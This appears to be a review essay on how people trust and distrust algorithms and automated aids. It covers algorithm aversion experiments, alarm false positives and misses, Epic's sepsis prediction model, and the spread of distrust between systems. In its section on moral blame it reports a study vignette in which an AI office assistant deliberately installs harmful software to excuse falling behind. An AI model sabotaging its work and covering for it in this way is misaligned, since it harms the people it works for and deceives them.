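Some experiments that seem to contradict algorithm aversion measure people's trust before any error. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. If someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, gets advice of 163 pounds and changes the guess to 156.5, they have moved halfway to the advice, so their weight on advice is 50%.

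In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, but participants moved their estimates 45% of the way towards it if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The corresponding figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of song popularity, and 38% and 26% for predictions of romantic attraction. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

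Logg and colleagues did not show participants any errors by the algorithm. They point out that the control groups in the 2015 studies also chose the model more often than they chose the human. The results of the two papers are therefore consistent for people who have not seen an algorithm fail, and many later authors were wrong to cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

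The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. A radiologist may be more like these professionals than like the lay participants, so she may not start with a preference for the machine.

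To find out whether people forgive machines less, researchers need to show the same error from a machine and from a person. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) did this in three experiments with 823 people in total, reported in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers in a chemical plant, with advice from an AI system, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half saw one obviously wrong recommendation, and the rest saw none.

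Participants trusted the human expert most in all three tasks. In the X-ray task, average trust was 82.6 for the expert, 65.7 for the AI and 69.6 for the conventional system. An error lowered trust, but the researchers found no sign that it lowered trust in the machines more than trust in the expert. They called the pattern an "imperfect automation schema", because participants seemed to expect less of machines from the start.

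The human in this comparison was an expert, whereas the human forecasters in the 2015 studies were ordinary participants. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, therefore compared an AI, a human expert and a human novice in another simulated X-ray task. Each adviser performed perfectly, then made errors, then performed perfectly again. Participants trusted the expert more than the AI, and the AI more than the novice. Trust fell after the errors and recovered afterwards, and forgiveness did not differ between the three advisers.

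The 2022 experiments resemble a hospital's situation more closely than the 2015 studies do, because the adviser that failed was still right 90% of the time and participants could follow or ignore each recommendation separately. However, the advice was simulated, and Rieger and colleagues could not tell how far participants believed that a human expert was advising them.

Other studies have mixed results. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) reports that people trusted fully automated personnel decisions less than human ones. But when a shortlist contained mostly men, which suggested unfair bias, people reacted similarly whether a human or an automated system had helped produce it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), by contrast, cites research by Renier and colleagues in which people lost trust in algorithms more quickly after errors, regardless of how severe the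 errors were.

Recent meta-analyses help explain why people prefer machines in some settings and humans in others, but they offer less evidence about forgiveness. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer humans otherwise. The preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. A radiologist might therefore praise an AI aid in a survey but still rely more on a colleague.

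Another meta-analysis, in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguished people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and found a strong preference for human advice among those who had to decide. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion to algorithms when participants only evaluated answers to economic questions. The difference between evaluating advice and deciding whether to follow it may be one reason why ratings and choices give different results.

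The term algorithm aversion is confusing because researchers don't always compare the algorithm with a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of correct algorithmic advice as aversion. By this measure, cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public both showed aversion in about 45% of cases. But people also discount good advice from other people. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved their estimates only 30–35% of the way towards human advice, although moving halfway would usually have been more accurate. The 2026 study had no human adviser for comparison, so its 45% figure may reflect people's confidence in their own judgement more than bias against machines.

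Most of this research also used simple advice, such as a number or a yes-or-no recommendation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that a conversation gives people more information about an AI's competence but also gives the AI more ways to persuade them. People might therefore judge a chatbot's errors differently from those of a statistical model.

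### Small changes in belief, large changes in choice

Biswas and colleagues found that people adjust their stated beliefs about an AI only about half as much as the evidence warrants. People in the 2015 studies also moved their beliefs only part of the way towards the truth, but they reacted strongly in their choices, abandoning a superior model after seeing 10 or 15 forecasts.

When a choice is all-or-nothing, a small change in belief can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose 100 radiologists each estimate how much more accurate an aid is than they are, and their estimates are spread evenly from −5 to +15 percentage points. At first, 25 of them think they would do better alone. If an error lowers every estimate by four points, that number rises to 45, so 20 more radiologists abandon the aid.

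The confidence ratings in Study 1 suggest that many participants were near the point where a small change in confidence would change their choice. The control group rated their confidence in the model 0.34 points higher than their confidence in themselves, while the model group rated it 0.11 points lower. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

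Much of the rejection may therefore come from people's habit of relying on themselves when the choice seems close. In Study 2, people who could earn a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose the model than people under the other payment rules. They were about as confident in the model but more confident in themselves, probably because the target was easier to hit. Self-reliance can't be the full explanation, because in Study 4, where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it.

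Anthis and colleagues measured behaviour on a finer scale, and their participants reacted much less sharply. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error in ten attempts to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who assumed the observed success rate would continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents rather than six. Participants may have bid cautiously because they disliked risk or doubted their ability to write a good prompt, but their bids show no sign of overreaction to additional errors.

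Thresholds don't fully explain the results of the 2015 studies. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when both groups reported the same difference in confidence between the model and the human. In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters perform expected the model to rank about 16 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about nine, yet they bet on the model less often than those who hadn't seen it perform.

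Some participants may have disliked depending on a system after watching it fail. The ratings may also be misleading, because Dietvorst and colleagues collected them after participants had chosen, and participants may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice. The studies can't separate these explanations.

The options people are given after a serious error therefore affect how many of them abandon the system. If a hospital asks its radiologists to either use the aid for every scan or give it up completely, many more may abandon it than one would expect from a survey of their beliefs.

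## Missed events and false alarms

A decision aid that gives warnings can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm when there is none. Most of the experiments described so far counted both as errors without separating them, but operators have reason to react to them differently. The radiologist should look harder at the scans her aid clears if it misses a tumour, and take its flags less seriously if it keeps flagging healthy lungs.

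Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler name each behaviour in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance is the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Because "reliance" usually means using a system's output in general, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second tendency.

In principle, compliance with warnings and reliance on silence can change separately, because compliance should depend on how often warnings are real and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. If an alarm gave many false warnings but never missed a problem, a rational operator would double-check its warnings and ignore the equipment while the alarm was silent.

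### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which changed on every trial. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure.

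One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One of these, prone to false alarms, sounded on all 40 trials with a failure and on 32 of the 40 without one. The other, prone to misses, sounded on only eight of the trials with a failure and on none of those without one. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

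| | Perfect alarm | Miss-prone alarm | False-alarm-prone alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.41 s | 0.37 s | 1.69 s |
| Agreement with true alarms | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| Agreement with correct silence | 93% | 82% | 92% |
| Agreement with the alarm's errors | – | 5% | 35% |

As the theory predicts, people with the miss-prone alarm responded to its warnings as fast as people with the perfect alarm did, but they trusted its silence less. They kept checking the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed.

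False alarms made people about four times slower to respond to a true alarm. The delay suggests that they were double-checking the gauge, though they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. They did worse overall than people with no alarm, taking an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds.

False alarms also made people rely less on the alarm's silence. The false-alarm-prone version never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even before any alarm or failure on a trial, their average error in following the target was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for people with a perfect alarm or none. The difference between the two unreliable alarms could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that false alarms were more distracting than misses.

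Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is poor. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because the alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Participants therefore had good reason to look at the gauge before the alarm sounded. With fewer false alarms, they might not have done so.

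By contrast, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that more false alerts made people less compliant but improved their performance on the other task. The evidence that false alarms weaken compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they also weaken reliance on the system when it is silent.

### Why most warnings about rare events are false

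Suppose the radiologist's department screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. The aid flags 90% of the people with cancer and 9% of the people without it. It catches 90 cancers, misses ten and raises 891 false alarms. Only about 9% of its warnings are correct, because healthy people outnumber cancer patients by 99 to one. A radiologist who has heard that the aid is "90% accurate" may expect nine in ten warnings to be correct, and may think the aid is broken when most of them turn out to be false.

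Then a newspaper reports one of the ten missed cancers. Aids like this usually calculate a risk score and flag a person when the score passes a threshold, so the hospital can reduce misses by lowering the threshold. Suppose that at the lower threshold the aid flags 97% of the people with cancer and 20% of the people without it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 90 | 97 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 3 |
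| False alarms | 891 | 1,980 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Share of cleared scans that are free of cancer | 99.89% | 99.96% |

The hospital has missed seven fewer cancers but had 1,089 more false alarms, or about 156 for each extra cancer caught. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, that is 13 hours of work for each extra cancer. The extra work may well be worth it if the staff have the time.

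However, the benefit disappears if staff who used to check every warning now skip about 7% of them, real and false alike. If they skip more, they will catch fewer than 90 cancers. They have some reason to skip warnings, because there are twice as many and each is half as likely to be real. They will see the extra false alarms every day but will hardly notice that cases without a warning are now less likely to be cancer, because almost none of those cases were cancer before. A change made in response to a loss of trust can therefore make staff trust the warnings less.

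It is hard to find a well-documented case in which a publicised miss led to a lower threshold and then to ignored warnings, but the numbers are realistic. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a model at nine US hospitals without showing its scores to staff. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in about 2.9% of the 198,494 hospital visits. At one threshold, the model flagged 82% of the visits with sepsis and 19% of the others, and only 11% of its flags were correct.

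### Does crying wolf stop people from responding?

False alarms can make people respond slowly to real ones or ignore warnings altogether, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Whether this happens seems to depend partly on how much effort it takes to check an alarm.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students operate a drill in a simulated mine while an alarm told them when a cart was ready. They compared four alarms that were equally good at telling ready carts from unready ones but had different thresholds. The alarm with the highest threshold detected 67% of ready carts with a 3% false-alarm rate, and the one with the lowest detected 91% with a 15% rate. Participants checked the cart after about 97% of alarms with every version.

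Participants gave up little by checking an alarm. Drilling earned three minerals per second and a ready cart earned 100, so a two-second check meant losing about six minerals and was worthwhile if more than 6% of alarms were real. In every version, most alarms were real. Participants therefore had little reason to ignore them, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have tolerated false alarms that took longer to check.

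Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In a field study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert sounded.

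In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, a similar share of alarms (44%) was false in the false-alarm-prone group, yet those participants responded much more slowly, so the share of false alarms can't explain the difference by itself. A more likely reason is that controllers are trained to watch the aircraft on radar and can judge an alert quickly, while the students had to interpret a difficult gauge. Still, a comparison of five facilities could miss a modest effect, and it can't show how controllers would respond if there were almost no false alerts.

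Some other field data look more like a cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances.

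But many alerts were very brief, and a controller who has already turned an aircraft away doesn't need to respond again. Friedman-Berg and colleagues also based their estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so the estimate can't show that nuisance alerts caused controllers to stop responding.

In one West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The two real alerts are too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond.

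In Sanchez (2006), *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision alarm. Those who had operated real farm vehicles were less likely to depend on the alarm's warnings than those who had not, perhaps because they felt better able to spot obstacles themselves.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alert takes more effort to check than a conflict alert, because a nurse or doctor may have to examine the patient and order blood tests. In 2018, Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when that risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

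*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

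Many of the correct alerts added little because staff were already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

The model had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 50%. MedCity News (2021) misreported the 63% as the share of patients the model classified correctly.

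Epic replied that Michigan had used a low threshold, which produces more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% the model already missed. A hospital system in Houston later used the same threshold of 6 on Epic's recommendation. No change of threshold could have fixed both problems, because the model was missing most cases while also raising many false alarms.

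Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to identify sepsis, which Singh considered imprecise.

#### How hospitals responded

Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the validation appeared, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the problem was wider. In the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 43% more alerts per day than in the weeks before, even though they had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

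The researchers used the same threshold throughout, so a change in patients can greatly increase the number of alerts staff receive even if nobody adjusts the system. But many of the remaining patients were very ill, and the study didn't measure how many of the extra alerts were correct.

Elsewhere, doctors ignored the sepsis alerts or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* (2026). The validation studies measured accuracy and the number of alerts, so they can't show how often staff ignored a correct alert.

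Some hospitals adopted the original model even after the Michigan study. Harris Health in Houston introduced it in December 2022, 18 months after the study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to Harris Health's two emergency departments over the following year. The model gave an alert in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, and half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Only 7.6% of all alerts came in the six hours before sepsis began.

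An inaccurate alert may still be useful if a hospital organises people to check it. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned patients to usual care or to care with Epic's warning and a team procedure for responding to it. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*) that the procedure worked well enough for MetroHealth to end the trial early and turn on the warnings for everyone. Epic has an obvious interest in this account, and the trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the team.

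#### The revised model

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022 with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

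The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The chance that a patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it was 82–92% for the new version and 65–84% for the old one. The table shows how the new version performed with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

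| Health system | Threshold needed | Patients without sepsis flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

With the old version, 7–14% of flags were right. Most flags are still false. A threshold that suits one hospital can also be badly wrong for another. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, for example, it would miss many more cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

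Researchers had also worried that the old model mostly repeated what doctors already suspected, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). When the new version was right, it typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics, depending on the health system, so staff have a better reason to follow its alerts.

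The number of false alarms depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without training it on local data. Counting each stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But staff can get repeated alerts about the same patient. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

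Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for several hours to reduce this burden, and Wong and colleagues recommended this in their 2026 study. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it made the model barely better than chance. An early false alert could silence a later true one, so muting caused misses. The simulation probably overstates the harm, because it counted an alert nine hours before sepsis as false, even though such an alert might have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely.

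## How distrust spreads to other tasks, systems and people

A nurse who has learned to ignore sepsis alerts may start to ignore other warnings on the same screen, even reliable ones. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has low functional specificity, because the failure of one function lowers her trust in the others. Distrust can also spread to other companies' products and to people who have never used any of these products.

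### From one task to another

Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment on grammar, travel planning and picture questions partly to measure this spread. They compared each person's final estimate of the AI's accuracy in one task with their first estimate for the next. People who ended a task with an estimate ten points higher began the next one about three points higher, or 4.3 points higher in a simpler analysis. At those rates, an error that lowers someone's estimate by eight points would lower their starting estimate for the next task by about 2.4 to 3.5 points.

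Some of this link may come from temperament, since an optimist will give high estimates for every task. The three-point figure is probably the lower of the two because it comes from a model that allows for lasting differences between people. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because it determined whether a participant had just worked with an AI that was right 30% of the time or 90% of the time. This difference predicted what participants expected in the next task, but not once the researchers controlled for what they believed about the AI after the earlier task. The earlier AI's performance therefore seems to have affected later expectations only to the extent that participants had noticed it.

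Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake, reasoning that a rational observer would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. The same developer usually builds all of an assistant's abilities, so poor grammar is at least weak evidence of poor travel planning. In the experiment, the researchers fixed each task's accuracy in advance, but participants couldn't know that.

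The betting game also gives some evidence that people distinguish between tasks when a system fails. In one version, each question was labelled as trivia or maths, and the system gave confidently wrong answers to only one type. Dhuliawala and colleagues estimate that bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. The fall on the other type was therefore more than half as large, even though the system had worked normally on it.

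That spread of distrust was partly justified. The system showed the same kind of confidence figure for both types of question, and the errors proved that a high figure could be wrong, so players who had relied on it for trivia had reason to doubt it for trivia too.

### From one aid to its neighbours

Modern cars combine several automated aids, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. According to Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, a driver whose cruise control fails might doubt only the cruise control (component-specific trust) or also doubt the car's other aids (system-wide trust).

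In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people followed a moving target in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form a single estimate of reliability for both aids.

In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) point out that with only two gauges, the worse aid made up half of the system. They describe a later experiment with four gauges in which one imperfect aid still reduced trust in the three perfect ones. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) tested eight gauges, with one aid that was right only 70% of the time. Distrust spread again, more so when that aid gave false alarms than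 when it missed failures.

System-wide trust can also lead people to trust a bad aid too much. Suppose an operator has eight aids, of which seven are always right and one is right 70% of the time. If she judges every aid by the group's average, she will expect each to be right about 96% of the time. She will then underrate the seven perfect aids by about 4 points and overrate the faulty one by about 26.

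Rice and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads when people only imagine a failure. In one study, 94 people online imagined a flight. For some, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation had failed. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. In a second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and for some of them the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full.

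After both failures, people trusted the devices less, including those that had not failed. The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in people's average ratings in the flight study and 33% in the car study. These figures overstate how much distrust spread to the other devices, because each average includes the rating of the failed device, and trust fell much more for some devices than for others.

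People who reported negative feelings about automation failures lost more trust in the devices that still worked. Age, income and knowledge of automation did not predict this loss. However, only about 50 to 60 people in each study imagined a failure, so the studies could easily have missed modest effects.

Passengers may also have had a good reason to generalise. Someone who sees oxygen masks fall for no reason may suspect that the airline maintains its aircraft badly, which could affect the landing gear too.

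Aids in one aircraft share an owner, but Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied unrelated algorithms in *One Bad Apple*. People who saw one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use the others, according to a summary by Biswas and colleagues. Richardson and colleagues explain this through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. Their short conference paper describes a single survey experiment, so other researchers still need to replicate the result.

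### Do AI failures spread further than human ones?

People also generalise from one person to another, so the spread of distrust between machines is unusual only if it goes further than the spread between people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) compared the two in 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total.

In the first study, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. The other studies used the same design with different services and samples. The last column of the table gives the gap in standard deviations.

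| Service | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | Online sample | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security | Representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Checks for benefit fraud | People trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | Online sample | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits | Parents and pregnant people | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
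| Consumer complaints | Online sample | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The gap is moderate and consistent. But everyone in these comparisons had read about a failure, so the ratings don't show what people expected beforehand. Some participants may already have believed that algorithms are worse than people at this work. In the study of unemployment benefits, Longoni and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling everyone that 35–40% of all such calculations are wrong, but the gap remained.

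The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as much alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people who do it at 4.46. To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. The rating for another algorithm then fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person. This is the best evidence that distrust had spread from one algorithm to the next, although the message was so emphatic that participants may have guessed the answer the researchers wanted.

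Knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference to the gap. The gap was clear only among people who scored above about 3.2 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology, where the average score was 3.4.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* also found in four experiments that people generalise more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. The paper offers a different explanation, that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who thinks every algorithm is rigid also thinks algorithms are alike in that respect.

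Moral blame can spread in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an office assistant that either deliberately installed harmful software to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the harmful act.

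| Study | Assistant | Rise for the assistant | Group | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about 720 people) | Chatbot | 1.90 | All chatbot assistants | 1.19 |
| 1 | Human | 2.63 | All human assistants | 0.82 |
| 2 (684 people) | AI | 2.79 | All AIs | 1.10 |
| 2 | Human | 2.88 | All humans | 0.10 |

In Study 1, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A clear difference appeared only in Study 2, where participants rated all AIs or all humans. That comparison is uneven because everyone has met thousands of people, so one more bad example should hardly change their view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly as a group, but this is true only of the change in ratings. Even after the harmful act, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15).

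The study is also about deliberate wrongdoing rather than error. A radiologist who reads that an aid missed a tumour has no reason to think the miss was deliberate, so she may react differently.

### People who only heard about the failure

The participants in these government studies had never used the failed algorithm, but reading a short account of its failure made many of them expect failures elsewhere. Longoni and colleagues also asked some of them whether they would apply for help if they needed it. People who had read about an algorithm's failure and would deal with another algorithm were less willing to apply than people who had read about a person's failure and would deal with another person. The gap was 0.27 standard deviations for disability benefits, 0.55 for family benefits and 0.52 for consumer protection.

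According to the researchers' analysis, the expectation of another failure explained only about a quarter of the gap for disability benefits and 30% for family benefits. The rest of the reluctance may reflect a dislike of having an algorithm decide one's case, which people might have felt without the news story. The participants also only said what they would do, and someone who urgently needs the money may apply anyway.

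Self-driving cars offer a test outside the laboratory, because most people know them only from the news. AAA, a federation of US motoring clubs, regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in one. In late 2017, 63% said yes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot system died in California five days later. In AAA's next survey, that spring, 73% said yes.

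With about 1,000 people in each survey, a ten-point rise is too large to be sampling error, and the timing suggests that the deaths contributed. But the figure had already fallen 15 points within a year from 78% in early 2017, so public opinion can change this much without a death to explain it.

A later accident had no such effect. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her, and California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. AAA found that the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars was 68% in early 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 61% in early 2025. The sharpest recent rise, from 55% to 68%, had come in the year before the accident.

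Surveys like these can show that opinion changed, but they are weak evidence of why. AAA interviews different people each time, months apart, and other news about cars comes out between surveys. The surveys also have no comparison group of people who missed the story. A better study would compare people who happened to answer the same survey in the days just before an accident with those who answered just after it, then survey both groups again months later to see whether the effect lasted.

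People who are afraid to ride in a self-driving car may still ride in one. But their fear could matter more than an experienced operator's doubts, because anyone it keeps out of these cars won't see one work.

### When generalising is reasonable

How far distrust should spread depends on whether the systems could share the fault. Suppose the radiologist has a second aid, which reads mammograms, and thinks each aid has a 5% chance of being broken, as in the earlier software update example. She expects each to be right on 88% of scans. If the original aid fails twice in a row, she should lower her estimate for it to about 67%.

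If the two aids have nothing in common, her estimate for the second should stay at 88%. But if both come from one vendor and she thinks a fault in one has an even chance of being in the other, her estimate for the second should fall to about 78%, even though she has not seen it make an error.

When an image-reading aid fails, the cause determines which other systems a clinician should doubt. If the vendor trained another of its aids on the same flawed data, the problem may affect both. If the hospital's new scanner produces unusual images, the clinician should be wary of every aid that reads them, including those from rival companies. An identical aid at a hospital with a different scanner may be fine.

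Distrust is easiest to justify when two organisations use the same software. Epic's original sepsis model missed most cases at the University of Michigan and later at Harris Health in Houston. Staff in Houston who had read about the Michigan results would have been right to expect trouble, though not to assume that Epic's revised model was just as poor.

Longoni and colleagues argue that the people in their studies generalised too much, because government agencies buy their algorithms from different contractors or build their own. This criticism is fair when someone assumes that two benefit calculators are the same, but it is weaker for newer AI products. Many companies now build on the same few general-purpose models, so two assistants with different names may share a fault.

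Users often can't see what two systems have in common, so they have to guess. They may judge by how hard a task is for humans, which is a poor guide. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which this led people to conclude too much from an AI's errors on tasks that humans find easy. For the same reason, a radiologist who sees her AI aid miss an obvious fracture might stop using it to find small lung nodules.

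## Why some operators keep relying on the system

After the same failure, one radiologist may go back to reading scans alone while a colleague keeps following the aid. The failure may not have changed the colleague's opinion of the aid. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, people reported the same belief as before on many trials. Or the hospital may have told everyone to keep using the aid. Even two people who lose the same amount of trust can make different choices, because each compares the aid with their own ability.

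### Trust and self-confidence

In a 1994 paper, Lee and Moray proposed that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand, and to work manually when the opposite is true. Suppose two radiologists trust an automated aid to be right on 90% of scans, and one failure lowers this to 82%. The first is confident that she would be right on 85% of scans by herself, so she switches to manual reading. The second is confident that he would be right on only 75%, so he keeps using the aid.

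Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, with an initial expectation that counts as much as ten past cases, the second radiologist would have to see three failures in a row before his trust fell below 0.75. The first radiologist would need only three correct results to bring her trust back above 0.85, but she won't see them if she has switched the aid off.

The rule describes what people do, which may not be what they should do. If the first radiologist overrates herself, she may have given up an aid that is better than she is, and the second may keep following an aid that has become worse than he is if he underrates himself.

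In his dissertation experiments with the pasteurisation plant, Lee asked operators to rate their trust and their self-confidence, and recorded when they used each of three automatic controllers. A statistical model based on the two ratings over time explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use, depending on the controller. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results.

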